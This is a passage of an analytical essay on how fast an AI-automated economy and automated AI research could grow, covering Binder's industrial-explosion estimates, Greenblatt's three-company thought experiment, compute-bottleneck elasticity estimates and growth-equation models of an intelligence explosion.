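In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast such an economy could grow. He assumes that AI can do all the work people do at a competitive price, and that technology otherwise stays the same. He uses US government data on what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 and what machines and buildings they owned. From this he calculates how fast the economy could expand if it used its output to build more of itself, including the robots and computers that replace its workers. No single factory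 has to copy itself, because steelworks, machine shops, power stations and other facilities together produce what is needed to build more of each.

Binder finds that output could double about once a year. The detailed version, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, gives a doubling time of 1.2 years if factories run at an emergency pace and nine months if they never stop. These figures allow for more expensive mining and for delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, but they assume that nobody consumes anything. With consumption, the doubling times in his examples are 2.2 years and 1.2 years.

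Robots could pay for themselves much faster than this. A $30,000 robot that works round the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The economy can't double every six weeks, though, because the new robots would need tools, buildings and electricity, and supplying those would take longer. The payback time would also lengthen as robots became common and the value of an hour's work fell. Binder finds that even if robots and computers cost ten times as much, growth would not slow significantly.

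A doubling time of one year applies to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Today's economy makes many consumer goods and few robots, so Binder expects total production to take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two.

Davidson and Hadshar also assume full automation in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), and Binder cites their estimate as agreeing with his own figure of about a year. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases of the process. AI systems first direct human workers, then machines reproduce without human labour, and finally manufacturing becomes atomically precise. They also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. Hanson could begin with atomic precision because he assumed only a modest form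 of it. Davidson and MacAskill place it last because they mean something much closer to Drexler's machines.

A yearly doubling is far more than most economists expect from AI. Binder argues that their forecasts imply that full automation will not happen, and he allows that they may be right. His tables can't show whether they are. Someone who reposted his interview with Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, made the seemingly fair comment that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

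### A power system that doubles in weeks

Binder allows for better technology in *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, where he designs a solar power system that abundant robot labour could reproduce as fast as possible. With present methods, electricity would be the slowest industry to reproduce itself in an all-electric economy that ran on solar panels. It would need about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, largely because manufacturers build panels to last 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel can wear out after a year and still have helped to make several others.

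His panel is a plastic film that robots unroll across the ground and pin down with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, slightly more than office paper. Batteries made mainly from iron ore store power for the night, and aluminium cables carry power 1,000 kilometres. The whole system takes about ten days to produce as much energy as went into making it.

If the factories that made the system took no energy to build and there were no delays, the system could double in about a week. The doubling time is shorter than the energy payback time because new panels start supplying energy before the old ones have produced as much as it took to make them. When Binder includes the energy used to build the factories, and the time it takes to build them and process the materials, the doubling time rises to 16 days. He also tries designs without batteries or long cables, and adds up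 to twelve days of transport delay at every link in the supply chain. The shortest doubling times still fall between about ten days and a month.

Parts of the design are unproven. Nobody yet makes the two-layer solar cells on a large scale, and engineers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, though it must last a year. Demand for iodine and caesium would also exceed known reserves at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings of the world's present power supply. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and designing cells without caesium.

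Even if all of this worked, he would have shown only that energy need not prevent the economy from doubling in weeks. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains, and he thinks they might well be harder to multiply. He also calculates that completely free energy would cut the doubling time of an automated economy that otherwise uses current technology from about seven months to five and a half. As in the example of free manufacturing, removing one cost helps only modestly, but here it raises the growth rate, so the effects accumulate.

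Some people look to biology for evidence that growth could be this fast. Fruit flies are complicated physical objects that reproduce themselves, and their population can double in days. Epoch AI accepts this as proof that physical things can multiply very quickly, but considers it, on its own, weak evidence about AI. Nobody knows whether the analogy holds, and it is "prone to reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with a different set of cases, such as elephants in reply to fruit flies.

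The comparison is more useful when it accounts for what the animals don't have to do. Flies eat food that other organisms have made, and they produce nothing except more flies. Binder considers algae and bacteria that live on sunlight and double every couple of hours, but he rules them out as a model for a power supply because they can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or move energy over long distances. His solar study is the only public example Epoch AI could think of that follows the approach it recommends.

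### Mines, permits, designs and customers

Binder has examined mines more closely than most of the other inputs on Hanson's list. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output. Over the first several doublings, he expects poorer ores to double or triple the equipment needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc, which would barely slow growth. Oil is a bigger problem, because the cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. In an economy ten times the present size, copper miners would be close to having to extract the metal from ordinary rock, which might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But Binder argues that aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment.

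When an input makes up a small share of costs, people would gain little if it became free, but they could still lose a lot if it ran out. Yeast, for example, is a tiny part of the cost of a loaf, but a baker can't make ordinary bread without it.

A reader of Binder's first post made this kind of objection about computer chips, whose production is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that extra production could make up for long lead times. But he admitted that a chip shortage might be hidden inside one of the larger sectors in his model. The reader was not convinced that more spending could expand such an industry quickly enough.

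Robot production faces a similar problem. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, output doubles about every three years and can't rise much faster until manufacturers build new factories. The supply of precision reducers, gears that let a motor move a robot's joint slowly and with more force, limits production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. That is 30 times current production, and Epoch AI expects the limit to rise. But Binder's transition involves tens of millions of robots of all kinds within a few years.

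Permits are harder to put into a calculation. Binder agrees that regulation will slow the growth of an automated economy, but argues that it probably won't stop growth, because if one state or country refuses the robots, another will accept them and become much richer. This is a prediction about politics, and his tables provide no evidence for it. Even a government that wants growth may take two years to approve a power line, and an economy that could double every year could grow fourfold in that time.

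Binder's yearly doubling requires no new science, but it assumes that capable robots and the AI to control them already exist. Engineers, human or artificial, would still have to adapt hundreds of industries to use them. Drexler's newsletter essay *Toward deep automation* treats this adaptation as the crucial step. Factories that produce at high speed may need many specialised machines, and the cost of designing those machines can limit progress. Automating the design and construction of production machinery therefore matters more than building a robot that can do every odd job in the factory.

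Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase is a little over three doublings, which would take more than three years if output doubled every year, but less than two months if the whole economy grew as fast as his solar design. After that, demand would have to come from elsewhere. Binder expects countries and companies to keep reinvesting so that their rivals don't overtake them, and one of his readers pointed out that an arms race can absorb any amount of production.

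There may also be some work that machines can't do. If people still had to do one task in twenty, Binder argues, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone whose job had disappeared could do the remaining tasks. That is plausible if the remaining work is easy to learn, but former drivers and accountants couldn't take it over in time if it required ten years of training. Hanson noticed a milder form of this training problem in 1998, when computers were getting cheaper much faster than anyone could train people who understood both computers and the businesses that used them.

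## How much faster would AI research go with many more and faster researchers?

An AI laboratory could avoid the training problem by running more copies of its AI researchers. A laboratory is also a simpler case than a whole economy, because AI researchers need little besides ideas and computers. We can therefore ask what happens if their number and speed rise enormously while the supply of chips stays the same.

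In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland (2025) compare three imaginary AI companies. An intuition pump is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for a thought experiment meant to draw out a particular judgement. Greenblatt wrote most of the piece, and the estimates are his.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
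| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All like the median employee of a leading AI company | Mixed, as in a leading company that has hired quickly | All like the 100 best in the world |
| Chips (Nvidia H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

NormalCorp is a leading AI company of the near future. About 300 of its staff are experienced AI researchers and engineers, and most of the others are ordinary technology workers. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI systems have taken over all the research. It has 200,000 AI researchers that each work 50 times as fast as a person, so each does 50 years of work in one calendar year. Working round the clock accounts for about a factor of three of that speed. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 chips for its 50 years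 and NormalCorp has 10 million for its one year, so that both have the same total compute.

AutomatedCorp's staff do the work of 10 million people at human speed. Greenblatt assumes that a fifth of the company's chips run these researchers, so each of those chips must do the work of five people. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) provides a rough check on the total. It starts from the roughly ten trillion tokens (pieces of words) that OpenAI's computers could generate in a day. AI systems in one set of tests used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that took up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. Greenblatt's 10 million is inside that range, provided that an AI as good as an expert takes no more computing power to run than today's systems.

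### The argument from symmetry

SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time and a fifth of its staff, so its staff work 1/250 as many hours in total. It also lacks NormalCorp's best people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year, or five weeks, to match what SlowCorp achieved with the same total compute.

AutomatedCorp has better staff than NormalCorp and 50 times as much time. The time factor is the same as in the previous comparison, but the number of staff rises 50-fold instead of fivefold. Greenblatt therefore expects the gain to be at least as large as the earlier loss, so AutomatedCorp would make algorithmic progress at least about ten times as fast as NormalCorp. His best guess is 20 times, which would let AutomatedCorp match a year of NormalCorp's progress in 18 days.

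This is a parity argument, like Hanson's argument about UberTool, but here it supports rapid change. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would be only a little faster than NormalCorp has to explain the difference. The argument can also count against rapid change. Someone who thinks progress depends mostly on compute, and so expects SlowCorp to do nearly as well as NormalCorp, should expect AutomatedCorp to gain little.

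Greenblatt defends the symmetry by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. Their AI researchers are only as good as our median ones, but they have as much compute as we do. If they compared the same three companies, with their own as NormalCorp, their step to AutomatedCorp would be much like our step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. We can see that this step would help them a great deal, but they might argue that more labour would achieve little, for the same general reasons that people give about our own step to AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt thinks we should make the same guess for both steps unless we have evidence that human researchers happen to be near the point where extra labour stops helping.

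This defence depends on our not knowing where we stand, and he accepts that experiments or a detailed understanding of AI research could overturn it. We already have some evidence. AI companies spend enormous sums on both chips and researchers, and researchers want more compute than they get. The slow aliens would have far more chips per hour of thought, so many of their chips would probably be idle or running experiments of little value. Our shortage of compute suggests that we are further along than they are. But it doesn't show how much further, because a company can be short of compute and still gain a lot from better researchers.

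### Crowding, start-up time and the best people

Doubling a research staff usually less than doubles what it gets done, because people duplicate one another's work and spend more time coordinating. Economists often represent this crowding with an exponent. If the exponent is 0.7, five times as many people do $5^{0.7} \approx 3.1$ times as much. Crowding probably gets worse as a company grows, so Greenblatt made the rise in staff much larger than the fall. With an exponent of 0.3 for the larger company,

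$$50^{0.3} \approx 3.2,$$

so multiplying the staff by 50 helps about as much as dividing it by five hurts. This is quite a generous allowance to sceptics, since an exponent of 0.7 throughout would make the 50-fold rise worth a factor of about 15.

One reader objected that a thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a 20-fold one. Greenblatt replied that most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from speed. With an exponent of 0.4 on the number of workers, about the lowest he had heard of, 50 times as many workers would be equivalent to only a fivefold increase in speed, while the AI researchers are already 50 times faster. He also set aside the risk that copies of one system would all miss the same ideas.

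A week may also be an unnaturally short time for research. People need time to settle into a project, and someone who only understands the problem by the end of the week will have no results. Greenblatt concedes that going from a year to a week would probably hurt more than going from a year to 50 years would help. He suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same total compute, and says that 50 uninterrupted years might allow some projects that nobody can finish in one year.

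The change in staff quality is not symmetrical either. SlowCorp loses its most brilliant people but keeps the same median, while AutomatedCorp raises everyone to the level of the most brilliant. If a handful of people supply most of the important ideas, losing them could be a disaster, while adding 200,000 more like them might help much less. For the two changes to be symmetrical, AutomatedCorp's best researchers would have to be better than any human by as much as today's best are better than the median. Greenblatt left such researchers out because people have no experience on which to base intuitions about them.

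There is a little evidence about how much researcher quality matters. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Tom Davidson, 2025) cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as a company's top employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. These are guesses about a situation none of the eight has seen, but they suggest that quality could account for a good part of Greenblatt's 20-fold estimate.

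### Wheat, land and water

A more serious objection is that NormalCorp has chosen its balance of staff and chips. If another dollar spent on researchers would achieve more than another dollar spent on chips, the company would hire more researchers until the two were about equally worthwhile. The other two companies are far from this balance. Greenblatt compares this with growing wheat, where a farmer with 100 times less water loses most of the crop, but one with 100 times more water and no more land gains very little.

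He doubts that this makes a big difference to AI research. The compute available for it grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years or so after AlexNet, the image-recognition program that began the present boom in 2012. If research worked well only within a narrow range of balances between compute and research labor, he argues, the field would have left that range long ago. He also points out that companies can't buy researchers who think faster at any price, so they didn't choose the present speed of human thought as part of any balance.

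Whether the objection succeeds depends on how labour and compute combine, and a simple calculation shows how much. Let $L$ be NormalCorp's labour and $C$ its compute, measured so that both equal 1, and ignore crowding and quality. SlowCorp then has $L = 1/250$ and AutomatedCorp has $L = 2{,}500$, while $C$ stays at 1. Suppose that research output is the square root of labour times compute:

$$Y = \sqrt{L \times C}.$$

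SlowCorp's output falls about 16-fold and AutomatedCorp's rises 50-fold. Now suppose instead that output is the harmonic mean of the two inputs, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller one:

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/L + 1/C}.$$

SlowCorp's output falls by a factor of about 125, and AutomatedCorp's nearly doubles. Both formulas give NormalCorp an output of 1 and SlowCorp far less, but one gives AutomatedCorp 25 times as much output as the other does.

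Both are special cases of a formula that economists use for combining inputs, known as a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $\rho$ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The harmonic mean has $\rho = -1$, and the formula approaches the square root as $\rho$ approaches zero. When $\rho$ is negative, output has a ceiling of $2^{-1/\rho}$ times its present level, however much labour the company adds. Davidson uses this ceiling to explain the compute bottleneck. The formula gives these results for several values of $\rho$:

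| $\rho$ | Ceiling with unlimited labour | SlowCorp is slower by | AutomatedCorp is faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (square root) | none | 16 times | 50 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 23 times | 24 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 33 times | 12 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times | 57 times | 5 times |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 2 times | 125 times | 2 times |

The last two columns move in opposite directions. The harder it is to replace labour with compute, the worse SlowCorp does, but replacing compute with labour is then equally hard, so AutomatedCorp gains less. This is a problem for the symmetry argument. If a reader is sure that SlowCorp would do badly because 800 people couldn't make good use of 500 million chips in a week, that is a reason to think the two inputs are hard to substitute for each other, and so to expect less of AutomatedCorp.

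Greenblatt's estimates fit a $\rho$ between −0.1 and −0.2 fairly well. They also fit the square root once crowding is included. His exponents make SlowCorp's labour worth about 154 times less than NormalCorp's and AutomatedCorp's about 162 times more, and the square roots of both numbers are between 12 and 13. Better researchers could then bring the gain up to 20.

The table also assumes that NormalCorp is in balance. In the harmonic mean, the ceiling is $1 + C/L$ times present output. If labour is now ten times scarcer than compute, the ceiling is 11 times present output, and if compute is ten times scarcer than labour, it is only 1.1 times. SlowCorp does more than 20 times worse than NormalCorp in both cases, so we can't use a strong intuition about SlowCorp to work out which balance is right. The slow aliens do have a point, though, because a ceiling calculated from the wrong starting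 balance could be far too low.

### A company used to being slow

SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and a commenter on *Slow corporations* wondered what anyone would do with so many. Training a large model normally takes longer than a week, so SlowCorp couldn't finish one ordinary training run. The commenter said researchers have developed their methods to suit the present ratio of labour to compute. Compute grew ten-million-fold, but over many years, so researchers had time to adapt.

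The commenter therefore proposed a different slow company, in a world that had always had few researchers and plenty of chips. It would have learned to spread training over far more chips so that it finished in a day, and would have automated much of the routine testing that people now supervise. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by far less than a company that had suddenly lost most of its labour. AutomatedCorp doesn't lack time to adapt, since its researchers have 50 years to change their methods. So the fair comparison is between AutomatedCorp and the adapted slow company, and the commenter said they had no idea how well that company would do.

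Another reader kept the present methods and changed the timetable. SlowCorp's 800 employees now work for about 200 hours in total, spread evenly over 50 years, and they have 200,000 chips. They might meet for four hours every year, look at the results of the last experiments, and start new ones that run until the next meeting. The reader thought this company would achieve a lot more than the original SlowCorp with the same labour and compute, because ten times as many chips generally can't finish a training run ten times as fast, since they lose too much time exchanging data.

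Greenblatt asked readers to ignore such difficulties and suggested imagining that SlowCorp's chips were each 50 times faster. That makes the comparison cleaner, but AutomatedCorp would still face the difficulty. Its researchers work for 50 years only by their own clock, so a training run that takes three months on the calendar would take more than 12 years of their time. They could do other things or run smaller experiments while they waited, but they couldn't use its results to plan the next run until it finished.

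Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, make a related objection to models in which progress depends only on a company's research effort. Such models imply that enough researchers could make unlimited progress almost immediately. But even infinitely many outstanding researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. This limit would remain even if AutomatedCorp had all the chips it wanted.

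### Are large experiments the real bottleneck?

Greenblatt's reply about wheat relied on the enormous growth of compute since 2012. Another reader objected that progress is limited by the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments not much smaller than the largest training runs. Davidson gives the example of an experiment that uses 1 per cent of a company's compute. Such experiments have needed more compute as the largest models have grown, so the number that companies can run has not risen anywhere near ten-million-fold. If this is right, the history of AI contains no evidence about what happens when labour becomes far more plentiful than experiments.

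There are good reasons to think that the size of the models used in experiments matters. Researchers often have ideas that work on small models but fail on large ones, or even make them worse. A reader also doubted that anyone could have invented reasoning models, or taught models to use tools, by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Models of that size weren't capable enough to learn such skills, so the experiments would have shown nothing.

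Greenblatt found it implausible that fairly large experiments would be so uninformative about still larger models. He also suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model. If it trained its best model with about a thousand times less compute than it had available, it could run many experiments near that size. He estimated that this would sacrifice a little over four years of algorithmic progress. A company whose research went 20 times faster could make that up in about ten weeks, though this assumes the speed-up that is in dispute.

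Davidson also replies that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If they make their algorithms twice as efficient, they can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. He also argues that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the total stock of AI chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he thinks it hasn't.

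That last reply is weaker than it seems, because the growth of training runs may itself have produced much of the measured progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) find that two changes could account for most of the progress in language models between 2017 and 2023. These were the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes bring larger gains when a developer uses more compute. Training compute grew about fourfold a year over this period, so algorithms could appear to improve steadily even if researchers were discovering little new.

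The finding is bad news for AutomatedCorp, whose total compute is fixed. But it concerns the compute needed to benefit from an idea, and a developer may need much less to discover one. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop each of 36 innovations in the large language models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed to use more than eight H100 chips, or more total compute than it took to train GPT-2.

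The half of the innovations that needed little compute may have been the least valuable, so they may account for less than half of the progress. Barnett also found that among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount needed doubled every year. AutomatedCorp could therefore probably make many small discoveries very quickly, but it might have to wait for available chips to make the ones that need a lot of compute.

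### Estimates from other industries

Economists have measured how easily labour and capital (machines and buildings) can replace each other in ordinary production. In American manufacturing, one estimate corresponds to a $\rho$ of about −0.4. If AI research had the same $\rho$, unlimited labour could make it only about six times faster. Davidson reports that estimates from across the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about two and 100 times the present speed.

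He thinks these figures make the bottleneck look tighter than it would be in AI research. Most of them describe what happens within a year or so, before firms can reorganise production to suit a new mix of inputs. Studies over longer periods find that labour and capital replace each other more easily, and AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise their work in weeks. The estimates also come from industries where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. AutomatedCorp's ratio rises 2,500-fold, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

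These economic estimates account for the number of workers, but not for workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. AI research also offers more ways to work around a shortage than a washing-machine factory does. Researchers with time to spare can design more informative experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and improve all the software that wastes computing time. Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten times is implausible. He settles on a $\rho$ between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds in the table to AutomatedCorp being 12 to 50 times faster.

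These are sensible reasons to distrust the manufacturing figures, but they don't show that his own range is right. He chose it partly because lower values imply ceilings that seem too low to him and to AI researchers he has talked to. This use of the formula therefore depends on much the same kind of judgement as the thought experiment about the three companies, so it isn't an independent check on it.

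### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure substitution between researchers and compute in AI research itself. They collected figures on staff numbers, wages, chip prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

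Whitfill and Wu's method uses the large fall in the price of computing relative to researchers' wages during this period. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by using far more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio. They report the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labour rises when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. In terms of the earlier measure, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, so the square root has $\sigma = 1$ and the harmonic mean has $\sigma = 0.5$.

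They first measured compute the usual way, as a number of calculations, and found $\sigma = 2.58$, which implies that labour can replace compute very easily. They then measured it as the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run, and found $\sigma = -0.10$. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

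The difference arises because the price of a calculation fell steeply during the decade, but the largest models grew so much that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages did. So the same companies' hiring and chip purchases seem to be a response to a falling price in one version and to a rising price in the other.

With equal weights on labour and compute and no crowding, the result of $\sigma = 2.58$ implies that AutomatedCorp would be about 800 times faster than NormalCorp, while the result of $\sigma = 0$ implies that it would be no faster.

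Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis without 2024 (when AI may have begun to help with research), with DeepMind alone, and with prices calculated differently. The version with frontier experiments always gave a result near or below zero. The version with ordinary compute varied more, from 0.89 to 2.77. They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies a ceiling. That ceiling would be very high, though, and the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from 1.

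A more basic weakness in the data is that the companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what the companies used for training, a ratio they took from a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. If this ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the estimates would be unaffected. But if the true ratio changed as models grew, both estimates could be wrong, and the one based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong, because the assumption fixes the number of those experiments in advance. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. The categories may not match exactly, but the later estimate gives reason to doubt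 the ratio.

Spending offers another clue. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share that it spends on an input shows roughly how much a small increase in that input would help. Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute and one-third on staff. The square root should then become a formula in which labour has an exponent of about one-third:

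$$Y = L^{1/3} \times C^{2/3}.$$

AutomatedCorp's gain falls from 50 times to about 14, and to between five and six with Greenblatt's allowance for crowding. To reach his best guess of 20, the higher quality of the AI researchers would have to multiply the gain by almost four. That is possible, given the survey Davidson cites. But this formula still puts no ceiling on the gain, and we can't tell from spending shares whether there is one, because they describe only small changes from the present balance.

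Nobody had settled this question by autumn 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with others, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) analyses when AI can take over research tasks from people. It mentions experimental compute as a possible bottleneck, citing Whitfill and Wu, but leaves a full account of compute to later work.

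Ho and Whitfill want researchers to run experiments instead of relying on company records, for instance by randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would vary both labour and compute, perhaps using AI systems as the extra labour to keep the cost down. They suggest a cheaper option too, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or twice both.

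Answers about doubling might not help much with AutomatedCorp. If a company doubles its staff and keeps its compute the same, the square root predicts a gain of 41 per cent and the harmonic mean 33 per cent, which few managers could tell apart. With 100 times the labour, the square root predicts ten times the output and the harmonic mean slightly less than twice. No company could hire enough people to test this, but one with capable AI researchers could assign 100 times as many of these to some teams as to others, hold the teams' experimental compute fixed, and see which prediction was closer.

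## When does a speed-up become an explosion?

AutomatedCorp's 20-fold speed-up would not be an explosion by itself. If human researchers double the efficiency of AI algorithms every six months, researchers working 20 times faster would double it every nine days. But if every later doubling also took nine days, progress would just follow the old curve at a higher speed. That could still be dangerous, since even a tenfold speed-up would, as Ord points out, produce a decade's worth of progress each year.

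The pace is unlikely to stay constant, though. Each improvement makes the AI researchers more productive, but it also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas tend to be harder to find. If productivity rises faster than difficulty, the nine days become eight, then seven. If difficulty rises faster, they become ten, then eleven, and the speed-up gradually wears off.

### The growth equation

Economists usually model this contest with one equation. If $A$ is the ability of AI systems and $t$ is time, then

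$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r.$$

The left side is the rate at which ability grows. The constant $k$ sets the overall pace, and the exponent $r$ measures how strongly present ability affects further growth.

When $r = 1$, a system with twice the ability improves twice as fast. It also has twice as far to go to its next doubling, so every doubling takes the same time. In general, each doubling takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the equation gives these results:

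| $r$ | Length of successive doublings, in months | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 24, 48, 96 … | A straight line |
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 … | Faster than a straight line, slower than exponential |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 … | Infinite after 41 months |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … | Infinite after 24 months |

When $r$ is above 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The curve rises more and more steeply towards a vertical line that it never crosses, called a vertical asymptote. Mathematicians call this a singularity.

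Making research 20 times faster multiplies $k$ by 20 but doesn't change $r$. If $r$ is below 1, no increase in $k$ can make progress accelerate permanently. Progress eventually explodes if $r$ stays above 1, even if it starts slowly.

### Crowding and harder ideas

The exponent comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

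Here $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent $\lambda$ represents crowding, as in the comparison of the three companies, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed staff, $r$ is $1 - \beta$, which is below 1, so a company that multiplied its staff once and never improved it again would see its progress slow.

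If AI systems do all the research and $A$ measures their efficiency, their labour is again $L = C \times A$, where $C$ is compute. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = 1 + \lambda - \beta.$$

With compute fixed, progress accelerates only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. If $\lambda$ is 0.7 and $\beta$ is 0.5, $r$ is 1.2 and progress speeds up. If $\beta$ is 0.9, $r$ is 0.8 and progress slows down, even though humans do none of the work. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

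*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, which is above 1 exactly when Ord's $r$ is. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the ratio run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research, but the likely range extends below 1 in two of them. With their average values of 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

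A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is strange because it implies that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, which is the opposite of crowding. With the same ratio, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months if $\lambda$ is 1 and about 32 months if it is 0.7. So the ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. The estimates may also be too high, because growing compute may have produced some of the gains credited to researchers.

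Measuring ability with a single number can also hide a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates how much research AI systems do per chip from the share of research tasks they can do. Progress gets stuck on the tasks that still need people if only efficiency improves, while the same chips have to cover more and more tasks if only capability does. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on the slower kind of improvement. On a scale where 1 is the threshold, the central estimate is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, and the efficiency estimate ranges from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress took off in 49 per cent of the paper's simulations, so on this evidence an explosion is about as likely as not.

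The value of $r$ can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45 per cent, but even infinite efficiency would cut it by only 50 per cent. Someone who measured $r$ early in the spurt might mistake the spurt for the start of an explosion.

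### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the standard equation, all growth that is faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. Suppose ability is proportional to the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from one another. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\log A,$$

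and $A$ eventually overtakes every exponential curve but is still finite on every future date. Growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after that is also faster than exponential. If the pattern continued, ability would rise about 310-fold in a year without approaching an asymptote.

Few combinations of causes would produce exactly this logarithm. Ord's more important correction is that an AI system has to finish its successor before the successor can contribute. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next one.

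Suppose $r = 2$, $k = 1$ and ability starts at 1, with time measured in years. The continuous equation reaches infinity after exactly one year. If a new system arrives only once a year, and each one adds the square of the present ability, the sequence is instead

$$1,\quad 2,\quad 6,\quad 42,\quad 1{,}806,\quad 3{,}263{,}442.$$

This is very fast growth for five years, but it can't become infinite, because a finite number of finite gains has a finite total, however large each gain is. An asymptote requires infinitely many rounds in a limited time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero.

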